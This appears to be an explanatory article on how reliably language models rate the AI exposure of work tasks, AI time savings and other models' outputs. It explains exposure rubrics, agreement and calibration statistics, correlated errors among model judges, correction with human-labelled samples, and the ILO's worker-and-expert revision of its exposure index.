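# Can language models reliably rate the capabilities and impacts of language models?

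## What models are asked to rate, and what reliable would mean

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023 researchers have also used these models as raters, giving a model a rubric (written instructions and categories) and having it assign scores. Often the models are rating AI itself. Economists have them judge which parts of an accountant's job AI could speed up, and AI developers have them grade other models' answers. The scores are used in labour-market research, government planning and the testing of new AI systems, so it matters how far they can be trusted.

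Models do four jobs of this kind. The most influential outside computer science is rating work tasks for exposure, the extent to which AI could substantially cut the time a task takes at equal quality. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. The tasks mostly come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version, and few research teams could afford to pay experts to read them all even once. For *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which produced the scores that most later work builds on, human annotators labelled about 2,000 broader work activities and only some of the individual tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled all of them. Mouchel and colleagues had seven freely downloadable models rate the whole list twice, giving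 about 263,000 responses, and each model fit on a single graphics processor.

A second job is estimating how much time AI saves. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude and estimated how long the work in each would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The saving is the difference between the two times as a fraction of the time without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead divides the time without AI by the time with it, so an 80% saving in Anthropic's terms is a factor of five in METR's. Randomised trials can measure time savings directly, but each covers a narrow kind of work, while transcripts cover whatever people use the chatbot for.

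Models also grade outputs such as essays, summaries, computer code and answers to customers. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a standard method when people would otherwise have to read thousands of answers.

In the remaining job, a model predicts its own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, showed models 1,140 programming tasks and asked, before any attempt, for the probability of solving each. Such predictions are useful because an agent, a model that acts through software tools, wastes money when it takes on work it cannot finish. Barkan and colleagues also point out that an agent that foresees its failures is more useful to a criminal, because a failed cyberattack can give the attacker away.

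In all four cases, language models are used to measure language models. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the US economic research organisation Equitable Growth, lists among the assumptions behind exposure scores that a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities. Except in the fourth case, though, a model mostly rates a related model rather than itself. In 2023, GPT-4 had to rate tasks for the models then available through ChatGPT, which were from the older GPT-3.5 family. The seven small models used by Mouchel and colleagues had to give ratings for a frontier chatbot with web access.

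The deeper problem is that the models used as raters change whenever the technology does. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) warn against treating evolving models as static instruments. They call the measurement foundation of this research "itself a function of the technology it seeks to evaluate", in a passage quoted in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026).

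### The exposure rubric and its score

Eloundou and colleagues wrote what is now the standard rubric. A rater puts each task into one of four categories, all defined by whether AI could at least halve the time the task takes.

| Category | Meaning | An example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | AI cannot halve the time at equal quality | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
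| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone can halve it | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2, exposure with added software | A chatbot alone may not, but further software on top of it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3, exposure with image capability | A chatbot plus a system that reads and makes images could | Reading text from PDFs |

"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted one that annotators could easily interpret, and they set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

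To assign these categories, a rater needs opinions about professional norms and existing software, as well as about what AI can do. Prescribing medication is classed as E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a human still has to make the final decision. Booking a restaurant table is also E2, partly because booking websites already exist and a chatbot alone adds little to them.

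Parts of the rubric are also out of date. In 2023 E2 covered summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up current facts on the internet, both of which ordinary chatbots now do without extra software. Some studies have changed the definitions, so "E1" can mean different things in different studies. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the categories for a system that browses the web and works in office programs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), a study of British jobs, lowered the threshold to a quarter of the time and had each model spread probabilities over the four categories instead of picking one.

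To get from categories to a number, researchers give a task a score of 1 for E1, a weight *d* for E2 or E3, and 0 for E0. The score of an occupation is the average over its tasks:

occupation score = (number of E1 tasks + *d* × number of E2 and E3 tasks) ÷ number of tasks

The usual *d* is 0.5. At that value, an occupation with one E1 task, two E2 tasks and two E0 tasks scores (1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 5 = 0.4. The same occupation scores 0.2 at *d* = 0, where only the chatbot by itself counts, and 0.6 at *d* = 1. Eloundou and colleagues report all three versions, as alpha (*d* = 0), beta (*d* = 0.5) and zeta (*d* = 1).

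Most studies also weight the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues give double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core to an occupation. If the E1 task in the example were the only core task, the score at *d* = 0.5 would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues instead weight tasks by the estimated time workers spend on them.

No experiment can settle the right value of *d*, because it expresses how much credit a task should get today for software that may not exist yet. The choice matters most when someone counts the workers whose occupations score above a threshold. The occupation in the example scores above 0.5 only at *d* = 1. Using the 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues count from 5.5 million to 74.1 million US workers above 0.5, depending on *d*.

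### Ranking, level and other terms

Suppose one rater scores three occupations 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The raters agree on the ranking (the order of the occupations) but not on the level (how high the scores are). The second rater puts two occupations above 0.5, while the first puts none there. A ministry needs the ranking to know which occupations to look at first, and the level to know how many people will need retraining.

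The common statistics differ in which of these they detect. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two raters produce the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and is 1 when one rater's scores, plotted against the other's, lie on a rising straight line. Both equal 1 for the two raters above, because a constant gap between raters affects neither statistic.

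Percentage agreement, the share of tasks that two raters put in the same category, does detect it, but can be high by chance. Eloundou and colleagues found about 15% of tasks to be E1. Two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree on whether a task is E1 in 0.15² + 0.85², or about 75%, of cases. An agreement rate of 80% on that question is therefore only about 5 percentage points above chance.

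Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same thing agree, whether or not they are right. A model that labels court reporting E1 in all ten runs is reliable even if no chatbot could halve a court reporter's working time. Researchers often express reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between tasks rather than between raters or runs. Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. An exposure score that actually measured how much office software a job involves could be perfectly reliable and still not be valid.

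Two more terms apply wherever there is an outcome to compare with, such as whether a model solved a task. Say a model gives its chances on four tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then solves the first and third and fails the others. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to the cases that turn out positive. There are four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, and in three of them the solved task had the higher score, so the AUC, the usual measure, is 0.75. (AUC, or AUROC, stands for the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

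Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. The model's average prediction was 0.75 and it solved half the tasks, so it was overconfident by 0.25. Models usually err in this direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average across 11 models.

A model can have one of these properties without the other. Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction in the example would correct the average and leave the AUC unchanged. A model that answered 0.5 for all four tasks would be well calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them. This is similar to the difference between ranking and level, and in both cases a constant error of level is easy to correct once somebody has measured the truth.

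### What averaging over models can and cannot remove

Researchers who distrust a single model often ask several and take the average. How much this helps depends on where the errors come from. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = true value + error shared by all raters + error of this rater + noise

The error in a model's rating has three parts. Noise is the variation in its ratings when it answers the same question more than once. Rater error is the model's own bias, such as a tendency to rate legal work too generously, which other models from the same company may also have. Shared error is the bias that all models have in the same direction.

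Suppose the true exposure of a task is 0.40 and the shared error is +0.10. Suppose also that a model's own error has a typical size (a standard deviation) of 0.09, and the noise has a typical size of 0.12. Combined, they have a typical size of 0.15, the square root of 0.09² + 0.12². A single rating will then usually fall within 0.15 of 0.50, between 0.35 and 0.65.

Averaging nine runs of the same model cuts the noise to a third, 0.04, but doesn't reduce the model's own error of 0.09. If nine different models have independent errors of their own, averaging them reduces both, so the combined 0.15 shrinks to 0.05 and the average will usually fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Averaging doesn't reduce the error the models share, so the true value of 0.40, which is within the usual range of a single model, is outside the panel's. Anyone who reads close agreement as a sign of accuracy is therefore worse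 off with the panel than with a single model. With nine hundred models, the average would usually be within about 0.005 of 0.50, still about 0.10 too high.

Reliability statistics do not detect errors that models share, because a shared error looks the same in the data as a real difference between tasks. In the British study, reliability rises from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of nine, but Henseke and colleagues stress that this figure covers only the errors on which models differ.

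An error that all the models share can also distort the ranking, which people tend to assume is reliable. Scoring every task 0.10 too high would not change the order. But if the models overrate writing tasks by 0.15 and rate warehouse tasks correctly, a writing task with a true exposure of 0.40 will score 0.55 and rank above a warehouse task at 0.50 in every model's ratings.

One likely source of shared errors is overlapping training text, which probably includes the academic papers and policy reports about which jobs AI threatens. A model could repeat the prevailing opinion in those documents without assessing the task at all. Henseke and colleagues add that workers hear the same public discussion, and it may influence what they call AI when a survey asks whether they use it. Someone might report AI-assisted problem solving, which is much talked about, and overlook an AI grammar checker.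 Ratings and survey answers could then agree partly because both reflect that discussion.

The other likely source of shared error is the training cutoff. A model's training text stops at some date, so its knowledge of current AI is always out of date, and models from the same year will have similar gaps. Mixing older and newer models in a panel turns some of this shared error into visible disagreement. Mouchel and colleagues try a more direct remedy, giving their raters passages from recent news and research. Newer models are not necessarily better raters, because their training text may record which tasks people already use AI for. A high score could then reflect current use rather than what AI can do.

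Researchers can sometimes measure models' shared error directly in grading, but not in exposure ratings, because those have no answer key. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the majority label on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391).

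A majority of annotators can be wrong, and on some of those items the models may have shared a defensible minority reading. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0, on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training does not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. It lists overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks among the possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

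### Exposure scores in policy

The 2023 scores are now used well beyond the study that produced them. Lund and colleagues call them a central empirical input to the debate on the future of work, and trace their use in a sample of later studies by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. Some of these studies cover Denmark and the United Kingdom, where researchers first had to convert American job categories into local ones. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure frameworks, according to Mouchel and colleagues, though not necessarily the 2023 scores. In California, researchers working with the state's employment department built a tracker that compares unemployment insurance claims across workers with different levels of exposure. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve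 more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) gives the example of a policymaker who uses such an estimate to decide where to spend scarce training money.

People who cite the scores have not always repeated the original caveats. Eloundou and colleagues warned that neither the human nor the GPT-4 labels were definitive ground truth, and that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if lists of tasks misdescribe how people work. Lund and colleagues find that policy-facing work keeps citing the scores without adopting the newer methods that try to address such limits. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that any score meant for policy should rest on outside evidence, be open to inspection and be rechecked regularly, since its validity decays as AI improves.

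Rechecking scores by running the old rubric through a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores, according to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a university article on research by Yin and colleagues. The new rater has its own error, so the difference between a 2023 score and a 2026 score reflects both AI progress and the change of rater.

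## Agreement between models and human annotators

Researchers who use a model as a rater usually check it by having people rate some of the same items. For exposure scores, the most important such check is by Eloundou and colleagues, because many later studies reuse their labels.

### How people and GPT-4 labelled the tasks

The researchers, three of whom were at OpenAI, labelled the work activities that clearly needed physical effort or manual skill themselves. Contractors labelled the remaining activities and some of the individual tasks. The contractors knew language models well from reviewing the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI, but they did not come from a varied range of occupations. For most activities, they also didn't know which jobs were involved, and one activity can cover very different work. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both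 to casino cashiers who cash cheques in person and to online merchants who email confirmations.

An early version of GPT-4 was given the occupation along with every task it rated, context that the contractors mostly lacked. Its instructions also differed slightly from theirs. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels shifted with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt, the choice of examples and the definitions of key terms. They adjusted the prompt until GPT-4's labels better matched a small set of their own, but left these adjustments out of the human version to avoid steering the annotators too much. Adjusting the prompt this way was sensible, but it produced some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human ratings.

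GPT-4's ratings also depended on the wording of the prompt. Under two slightly different prompts, it gave a task the same label only 76% of the time. Across 750 occupations, the average human exposure score was 0.29, while GPT-4's average was higher with the first prompt (0.33) and lower with the second (0.26).

### How often they agreed

The table compares the human labels with those from GPT-4's first prompt, which supplied the model scores for the rest of the study. The averages are over tasks.

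| What counts as exposed | Same label | Correlation | Human average | GPT-4 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| E1, plus E2 and E3 at half weight | 65.6% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| E1, E2 and E3, all in full | 82.1% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The middle row is the strictest comparison, because ratings counted as a match only if both raters chose the same one of three labels (Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2). Its 65.6% agreement rate covers only task labels, since GPT-4 never rated the 2,087 broader activities separately.

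The 80.8% agreement in the top row is only a little above chance, because so few tasks are rated E1, meaning that a chatbot could speed them up by itself. The figures in the table imply that GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on E1 for only about 5% of tasks, which is about a third of the tasks that the humans rated E1.

The nearly equal averages in that row also hide a disagreement about which workers a chatbot could help most. In occupations that usually require a master's degree, people put 26% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 put 14%. In occupations that require a vocational certificate, people put 7% in E1 and GPT-4 put 15%.

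When added software counts in full, the correlation is far higher, but GPT-4 rates more tasks as exposed than people do. By the same arithmetic, about 13% of tasks were exposed according to GPT-4 but not people, and about 4% according to people but not GPT-4. The gap is wider for occupations in which every task is exposed. People found 15 such occupations and GPT-4 found 86, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries. An occupation often has around 20 tasks, and a single E0 rating takes it off the list, so a modest difference per task has a large effect on the count.

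Eloundou and colleagues based their main results on the human labels. In the 2024 *Science* version of the study, they estimated that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface, and just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

"GPTs are GPTs" reports high agreement between people and GPT-4 on whole occupations, partly because averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of the noise and partly because many occupations are easy to rate. For example, neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers.

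A newer measure suggests how much these easy cases contribute to the agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three recent models to score nearly 18,000 tasks, after setting aside tasks AI cannot do for physical reasons. The resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 scores and at 0.85 to 0.89 with the human version of those scores. With physical tasks removed from both measures, the first correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the range of scores narrows, and the two measures don't assess quite the same thing. Still, a correlation above 0.9 seems to show mostly that raters can tell physical work such as roofing from desk work such as bookkeeping. It is much weaker evidence that they can rank desk jobs such as bookkeeping and law against each other, which is the harder and more useful comparison.

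Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements systematically, but they noticed three kinds of task that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating. In some, such as meetings and negotiations, AI could help only if several people changed their habits. Others, such as counselling, are subject to rules or norms that call for human judgement or empathy. The rest, such as booking a table, are already handled by existing software. A rater with perfect knowledge of AI could still have trouble with these tasks, because the disagreements are not mainly about what a language model can do.

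### How often people agree with each other

It is hard to say whether 66% is a good result without knowing how often two people would agree. *Working with AI* (2025) measured agreement between people on a similar kind of task. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, identified the work activities involved in a conversation with an AI system and rated the scope of AI's impact on them, and three people did the same for a test set. Pairs of people reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 to 0.58 on the choice of activities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This means people disagreed a good deal about which work activities a conversation involved.

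When two people rated the scope of impact of what the user was trying to do, their ratings differed by 0.94 points on average, while a person's rating differed from GPT-4o's by 1.06. For what the AI did, the gaps were 1.05 and 1.23. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other, and this shortfall was larger for rating scope than for picking activities. This is a small test of one model, but it suggests that a model that is good at sorting text into categories isn't necessarily as good at judging what AI can do.

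### A check in which the researchers broke the ties

In *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tried to find out who was right when a model and people disagreed. They had GPT-4o label 1,866 O*NET tasks as mental or physical, predictable or unpredictable, and collaborative or individual. These labels describe the work itself, so assigning them requires no opinion about AI. For 77 of the tasks, they compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of three crowd workers from a group of 24.

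GPT-4o matched the majority on 66% of tasks for predictability, 73% for mental or physical, and 79% for collaboration. Kim and colleagues call this moderate to high agreement, but it seems rather low for two-option questions, where random guessing gets 50% if both answers are equally common.

Three of the researchers then labelled the disputed tasks and discussed any they still disagreed on. They sided with GPT-4o in 52% of disputes about mental or physical work, 82% of those about predictability and 81% of those about collaboration. They therefore concluded that GPT-4o's labels were accurate and used them for the whole analysis.

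The check is weaker than it looks. The 52% is 11 of 21 tasks, no better than a coin toss. The other two results do favour the model, but GPT-4o's prompt contained definitions with worked examples and explanations, while Kim and colleagues gave the crowd workers no examples, to avoid biasing them. The researchers shared the understanding behind their own prompt, so when they sided with GPT-4o, they may have been confirming that it had followed their examples rather than that it was right. They also looked only at disputed tasks, so they could not have found a mistake that GPT-4o and the crowd workers both made.

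The choice of labels affected at least one finding. Among the 29 sampled tasks with no close link to an AI patent, the tasks looked more unpredictable than expected by chance with GPT-4o's labels, but more predictable with the crowd workers' labels. Neither result is firm with so few tasks, but the study's main text reports the result from GPT-4o's labels, that such tasks tend to be unpredictable.

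### Tests of models as annotators in general

Researchers use language models to annotate many things besides exposure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from 2023, including one by Gilardi and colleagues, in which models such as ChatGPT outperformed experienced crowd workers on some tasks at a much lower cost. But outperforming crowd workers doesn't show that a model can label specialised material well, so the paper compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine, using 200 items from each of five datasets. With a plain prompt, the four models without extended reasoning averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy. The best score on one legal dataset was 86.5%, while no model scored above 47% on the other. Asking the four models to reason step by step lowered the average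 accuracy of each.

Tseng and colleagues also let three models read each other's answers and reasons and then revise their own. After two rounds, the models agreed almost perfectly. Accuracy also rose, but it stayed below the share of items that at least one model had initially answered correctly. So on some items, the models agreed on a wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one.

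Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which many kinds of rating don't have. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead tests whether a model is a good enough substitute for one of the human annotators. Researchers leave out each annotator in turn and check whether the model agrees with the others about as well as the omitted annotator did, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. If the model succeeds against at least half of the annotators, the researchers can justify using it.

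This works only if the same people label every item, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label and measures how much the panel's agreement changes, repeating this 300 times on resampled items. A model passes if the panel's disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and has to stay below 0.44, so agreement has to stay above 0.56.

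Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. Many of the 18 were small models that anyone can download, which lowers the overall rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed on about half of theirs.

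Results varied greatly by dataset. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others. On one of those four, a dataset on loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly (0.90), but swapping in even the best model cut agreement to 0.61. A model's success on one rating task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another, and the test did not include rating exposure.

Passing the test also means little when human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is below 0.2 in most of their datasets in which people choose between AI outputs.

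One of the image datasets also had an independent answer key, which made it possible to check whether models that passed the test were also accurate. People were 94% accurate on this dataset. Of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, but it comes from a dataset on which people are nearly always right. Any test that relies on human labels may miss a bias that people and the model share.

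People and models don't always make the same mistakes, though. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, Wu (2026) had two people and GPT-5.4 label 14 linguistic features in sentences containing Chinese colour words. The features that people found hard tended to be hard for GPT-5.4 too (a correlation of 0.88), but the sentences that people found hard were almost unrelated to the ones GPT-5.4 found hard (0.02). Even after a second attempt, five of the features remained too poorly defined for the two people to label consistently. Wu suggests using the model as an additional annotator, not a replacement, and only for features that people can label reliably. For exposure, that would mean first finding out which parts of the rubric people can apply consistently.

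### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

Researchers usually use labels to answer a further question, such as whether two groups differ or whether exposed workers lose their jobs more often. A mostly correct set of labels can still lead to the wrong answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. "Hacking" here refers to "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result.

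They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A model's labels counted as misleading if they showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed it in the opposite direction.

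Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in about half. The most common error was missing a real difference. Even when a model's labels correctly revealed a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

These figures need some care because two analyses with nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. Baumann and colleagues found that error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But accuracy was a poor guide to the risk of false conclusions, and explained less of it than the nature of the task did. Agreement between human annotators did not predict this risk, and model labels led to false conclusions even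 on some tasks where experts agreed perfectly.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, because no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. Rewording a prompt could still change the answer to a particular question, so this result is compatible with the sensitivity to wording that Eloundou and colleagues described. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences.

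Exposure scores carry the same risk when economists put them into regressions. Yin and colleagues found that a county-level estimate changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which rater supplied the scores.

### Correcting a model with a human-labelled sample

One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items, measure how far the model is off on the sample and adjust its overall result by that amount. With each label written as 1 for exposed and 0 for not exposed:

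corrected share = model's share on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 50% of 10,000 tasks as exposed. On a random sample of 200 tasks, it also labels 50% as exposed, while human annotators label 35%. Subtracting this 15-percentage-point difference from the model's share for all 10,000 tasks gives a corrected share of 35%.

The human labels alone would also have given 35% here, but the model's labels help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the 200 tasks happened to include too little office work, and the model called 46% of them exposed while people called 31% exposed. The estimate from the human labels alone would then be 31%. But the model called 50% of all 10,000 tasks exposed, which shows that the sample was unusual, and the corrected share is still 50 − 15 = 35%.

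The correction improves precision more when the model and people agree on more of the individual tasks. In the example, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points. If the model and people disagree on 18% of tasks, as GPT-4 and the annotators did when added software counted in full, the correction reduces the margin to about 5.5 points. At 25% disagreement the correction no longer helps, and if they disagree on a third of tasks, the margin grows to 7.7 points and the researcher would do better to use the human labels alone. Giving the model's labels less weight when they match human labels poorly avoids this loss, but those labels then add little precision.

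The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. The 77 tasks that Kim and colleagues checked don't meet this requirement, because the researchers picked the most typical tasks in each cluster of similar ones. Checking only the cases where a model seems unsure would also give a misleading average, unless the researcher corrected for how those cases were chosen.

The simple correction also fixes only the overall share. It doesn't identify which tasks the model got wrong, and it can leave the ranking of occupations as inaccurate as before. For direct exposure in 2023, the average difference between people and GPT-4 was close to zero, so this correction would have changed almost nothing, even though the differences for graduates and non-graduates were in opposite directions. Correcting each group separately requires a sample from each group. O*NET has about 1,000 occupations,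 so a sample of 200 tasks would leave most of them without any human labels.

Corrections for regressions follow the same idea, and Baumann and colleagues tested them among 21 ways of using human labels. The corrections reduced false positives to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 40% of cases, compared with about 10% when using 100 human labels alone. A small human-labelled sample was often the better choice for researchers mainly concerned with avoiding false positives.

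### Human labels of exposure are also opinions

All of these corrections move the result towards the human labels, which improves it if people are right about the tasks in the sample. But suppose timing workers with and without AI showed that AI halves the time for only 20% of the tasks in the example. The corrected estimate of 35% would still be far too high, and more labels from the same kind of annotator would not fix that.

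People and models can also agree because the rubric determines the rating. The 2023 rubric lists translation and summarising medium-length documents under E1, and instructs raters to choose E0 for any task that needs a high degree of human interaction. Two raters who follow these rules will agree on many tasks whatever they believe about AI, including any that the rules misclassify.

Randomised trials cover some tasks, so Equitable Growth slightly overstates the problem when it argues that nobody can know whether current exposure estimates are correct because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. But for most of O*NET the only standard is somebody's judgement, so it matters whose. The annotators in 2023 knew a lot about language models but had little experience of most of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that high-quality labels would have to come from people who do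 the work, or at least know it in depth.

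## Comparing models with workers and experts

Two studies published in 2025 asked large numbers of workers about AI and their tasks. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, used workers' ratings to correct an index that GPT-4 had produced alone. Researchers at Stanford University asked workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over, and asked AI specialists which tasks it was able to take over.

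### How the ILO corrected its index

For the ILO's first index, in 2023, GPT-4 scored tasks from their descriptions in the international classification of occupations. Scores ran from 0, if generative AI could not automate the task, to 1, if AI could do it without a human operator. The standard for a high score is stricter than under the exposure rubric, since AI can halve the time a task takes and still need someone to supervise it.

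For the new version, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, started from Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks, about nine times as many as the international one. They had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 score all of them. All three models gave clerical work high scores but differed on much of the rest. Gemini scored most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two OpenAI models used the middle of the scale more. Gmyrek and colleagues found it difficult to judge which model to follow, so they sought human judgments.

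The researchers surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland about a sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, using a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped 105 people who mostly answered "don't know", which left 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.

Most of these people were not rating their own work. The survey sorted occupations into nine broad groups, and the one for professionals includes both actors and chemists. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. People who knew the task, used AI often or expected AI to transform their occupation gave higher scores. Gmyrek and colleagues considered giving some respondents more weight but decided against it, partly because someone who expects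 a transformation may be well informed or just anxious.

Next, specialists from the ILO, a Polish research institute and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks. They saw the workers' average score for each task and could keep it or enter their own. Seeing the averages probably kept their scores closer to the workers', but the gaps were still large. For craft work, machine operation and farming, the experts consistently gave lower scores than the workers. For clerical and professional work, they raised some scores and lowered others. The table shows some of the largest revisions.

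| Task | Workers | Experts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding by various methods | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Installing robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Running a card game | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Making estimates for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Organising activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

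Workers who gave welding a middling score may have been thinking of robots. The survey's introduction explained that generative AI produces things like text, images and speech, but the sample question asked how far "artificial intelligence" could automate each task. Some of the gap on manual work may therefore exist because the two groups rated different technologies.

GPT-4o and Gemini then set a final score for each of the 608 tasks. To keep the models from defaulting to the experts' scores, the prompt described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge. In all six examples, the final score is still closer to the experts' score. The two models' scores correlated at 0.96, which is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of validity. Gmyrek and colleagues present the correlation as evidence that models converge when they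 have enough background information, but both models had seen the same pair of human scores, and raters who each choose a number near or between the same two figures will usually agree closely.

The models adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 surveyed tasks by comparing them with similar tasks that the experts had reviewed. All 2,861 final scores then served as examples for a model that scored new tasks. For each new task, the prompt included the 50 highest-scoring examples, the 50 lowest and the 30 most similar in meaning. When the researchers tested this model on held-back tasks, its average error was 0.05 for tasks that the experts had reviewed and 0.07 for the others. Because models had also helped set the scores used to measure this error, the test mainly checks whether the index is consistent with itself.

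Finally, the model rescored the 3,265 tasks in the international classification. The new scores for 364 of them differed from the 2023 scores by more than a quarter. The researchers voted on these. They still disagreed on 64, which they discussed until they reached a consensus.

### What changed from the 2023 index

The average score across occupations barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, but the scores of tasks within an occupation became more alike. Clerical occupations still scored highest, though their scores fell. In 2023 GPT-4 had scored some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues now consider those scores overly optimistic because the tasks still take substantial human effort. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations.

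The share of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure fell from about 32% to 24%, while the share in the highest category rose from 2.3% to 3.3%. The ILO redefined its categories at the same time, so neither change is due only to different ratings.

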